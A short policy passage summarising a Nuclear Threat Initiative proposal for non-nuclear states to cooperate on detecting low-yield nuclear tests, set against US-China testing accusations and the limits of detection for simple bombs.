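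The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks* suggests that a small group of countries without nuclear weapons work together on detecting low-yield nuclear tests. Washington has accused China of conducting such tests, and Trump has told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Better detection could settle some of these accusations before they become a reason for others to test. It would do less to stop a country from building simple bombs, since South Africa built six without a confirmed test.
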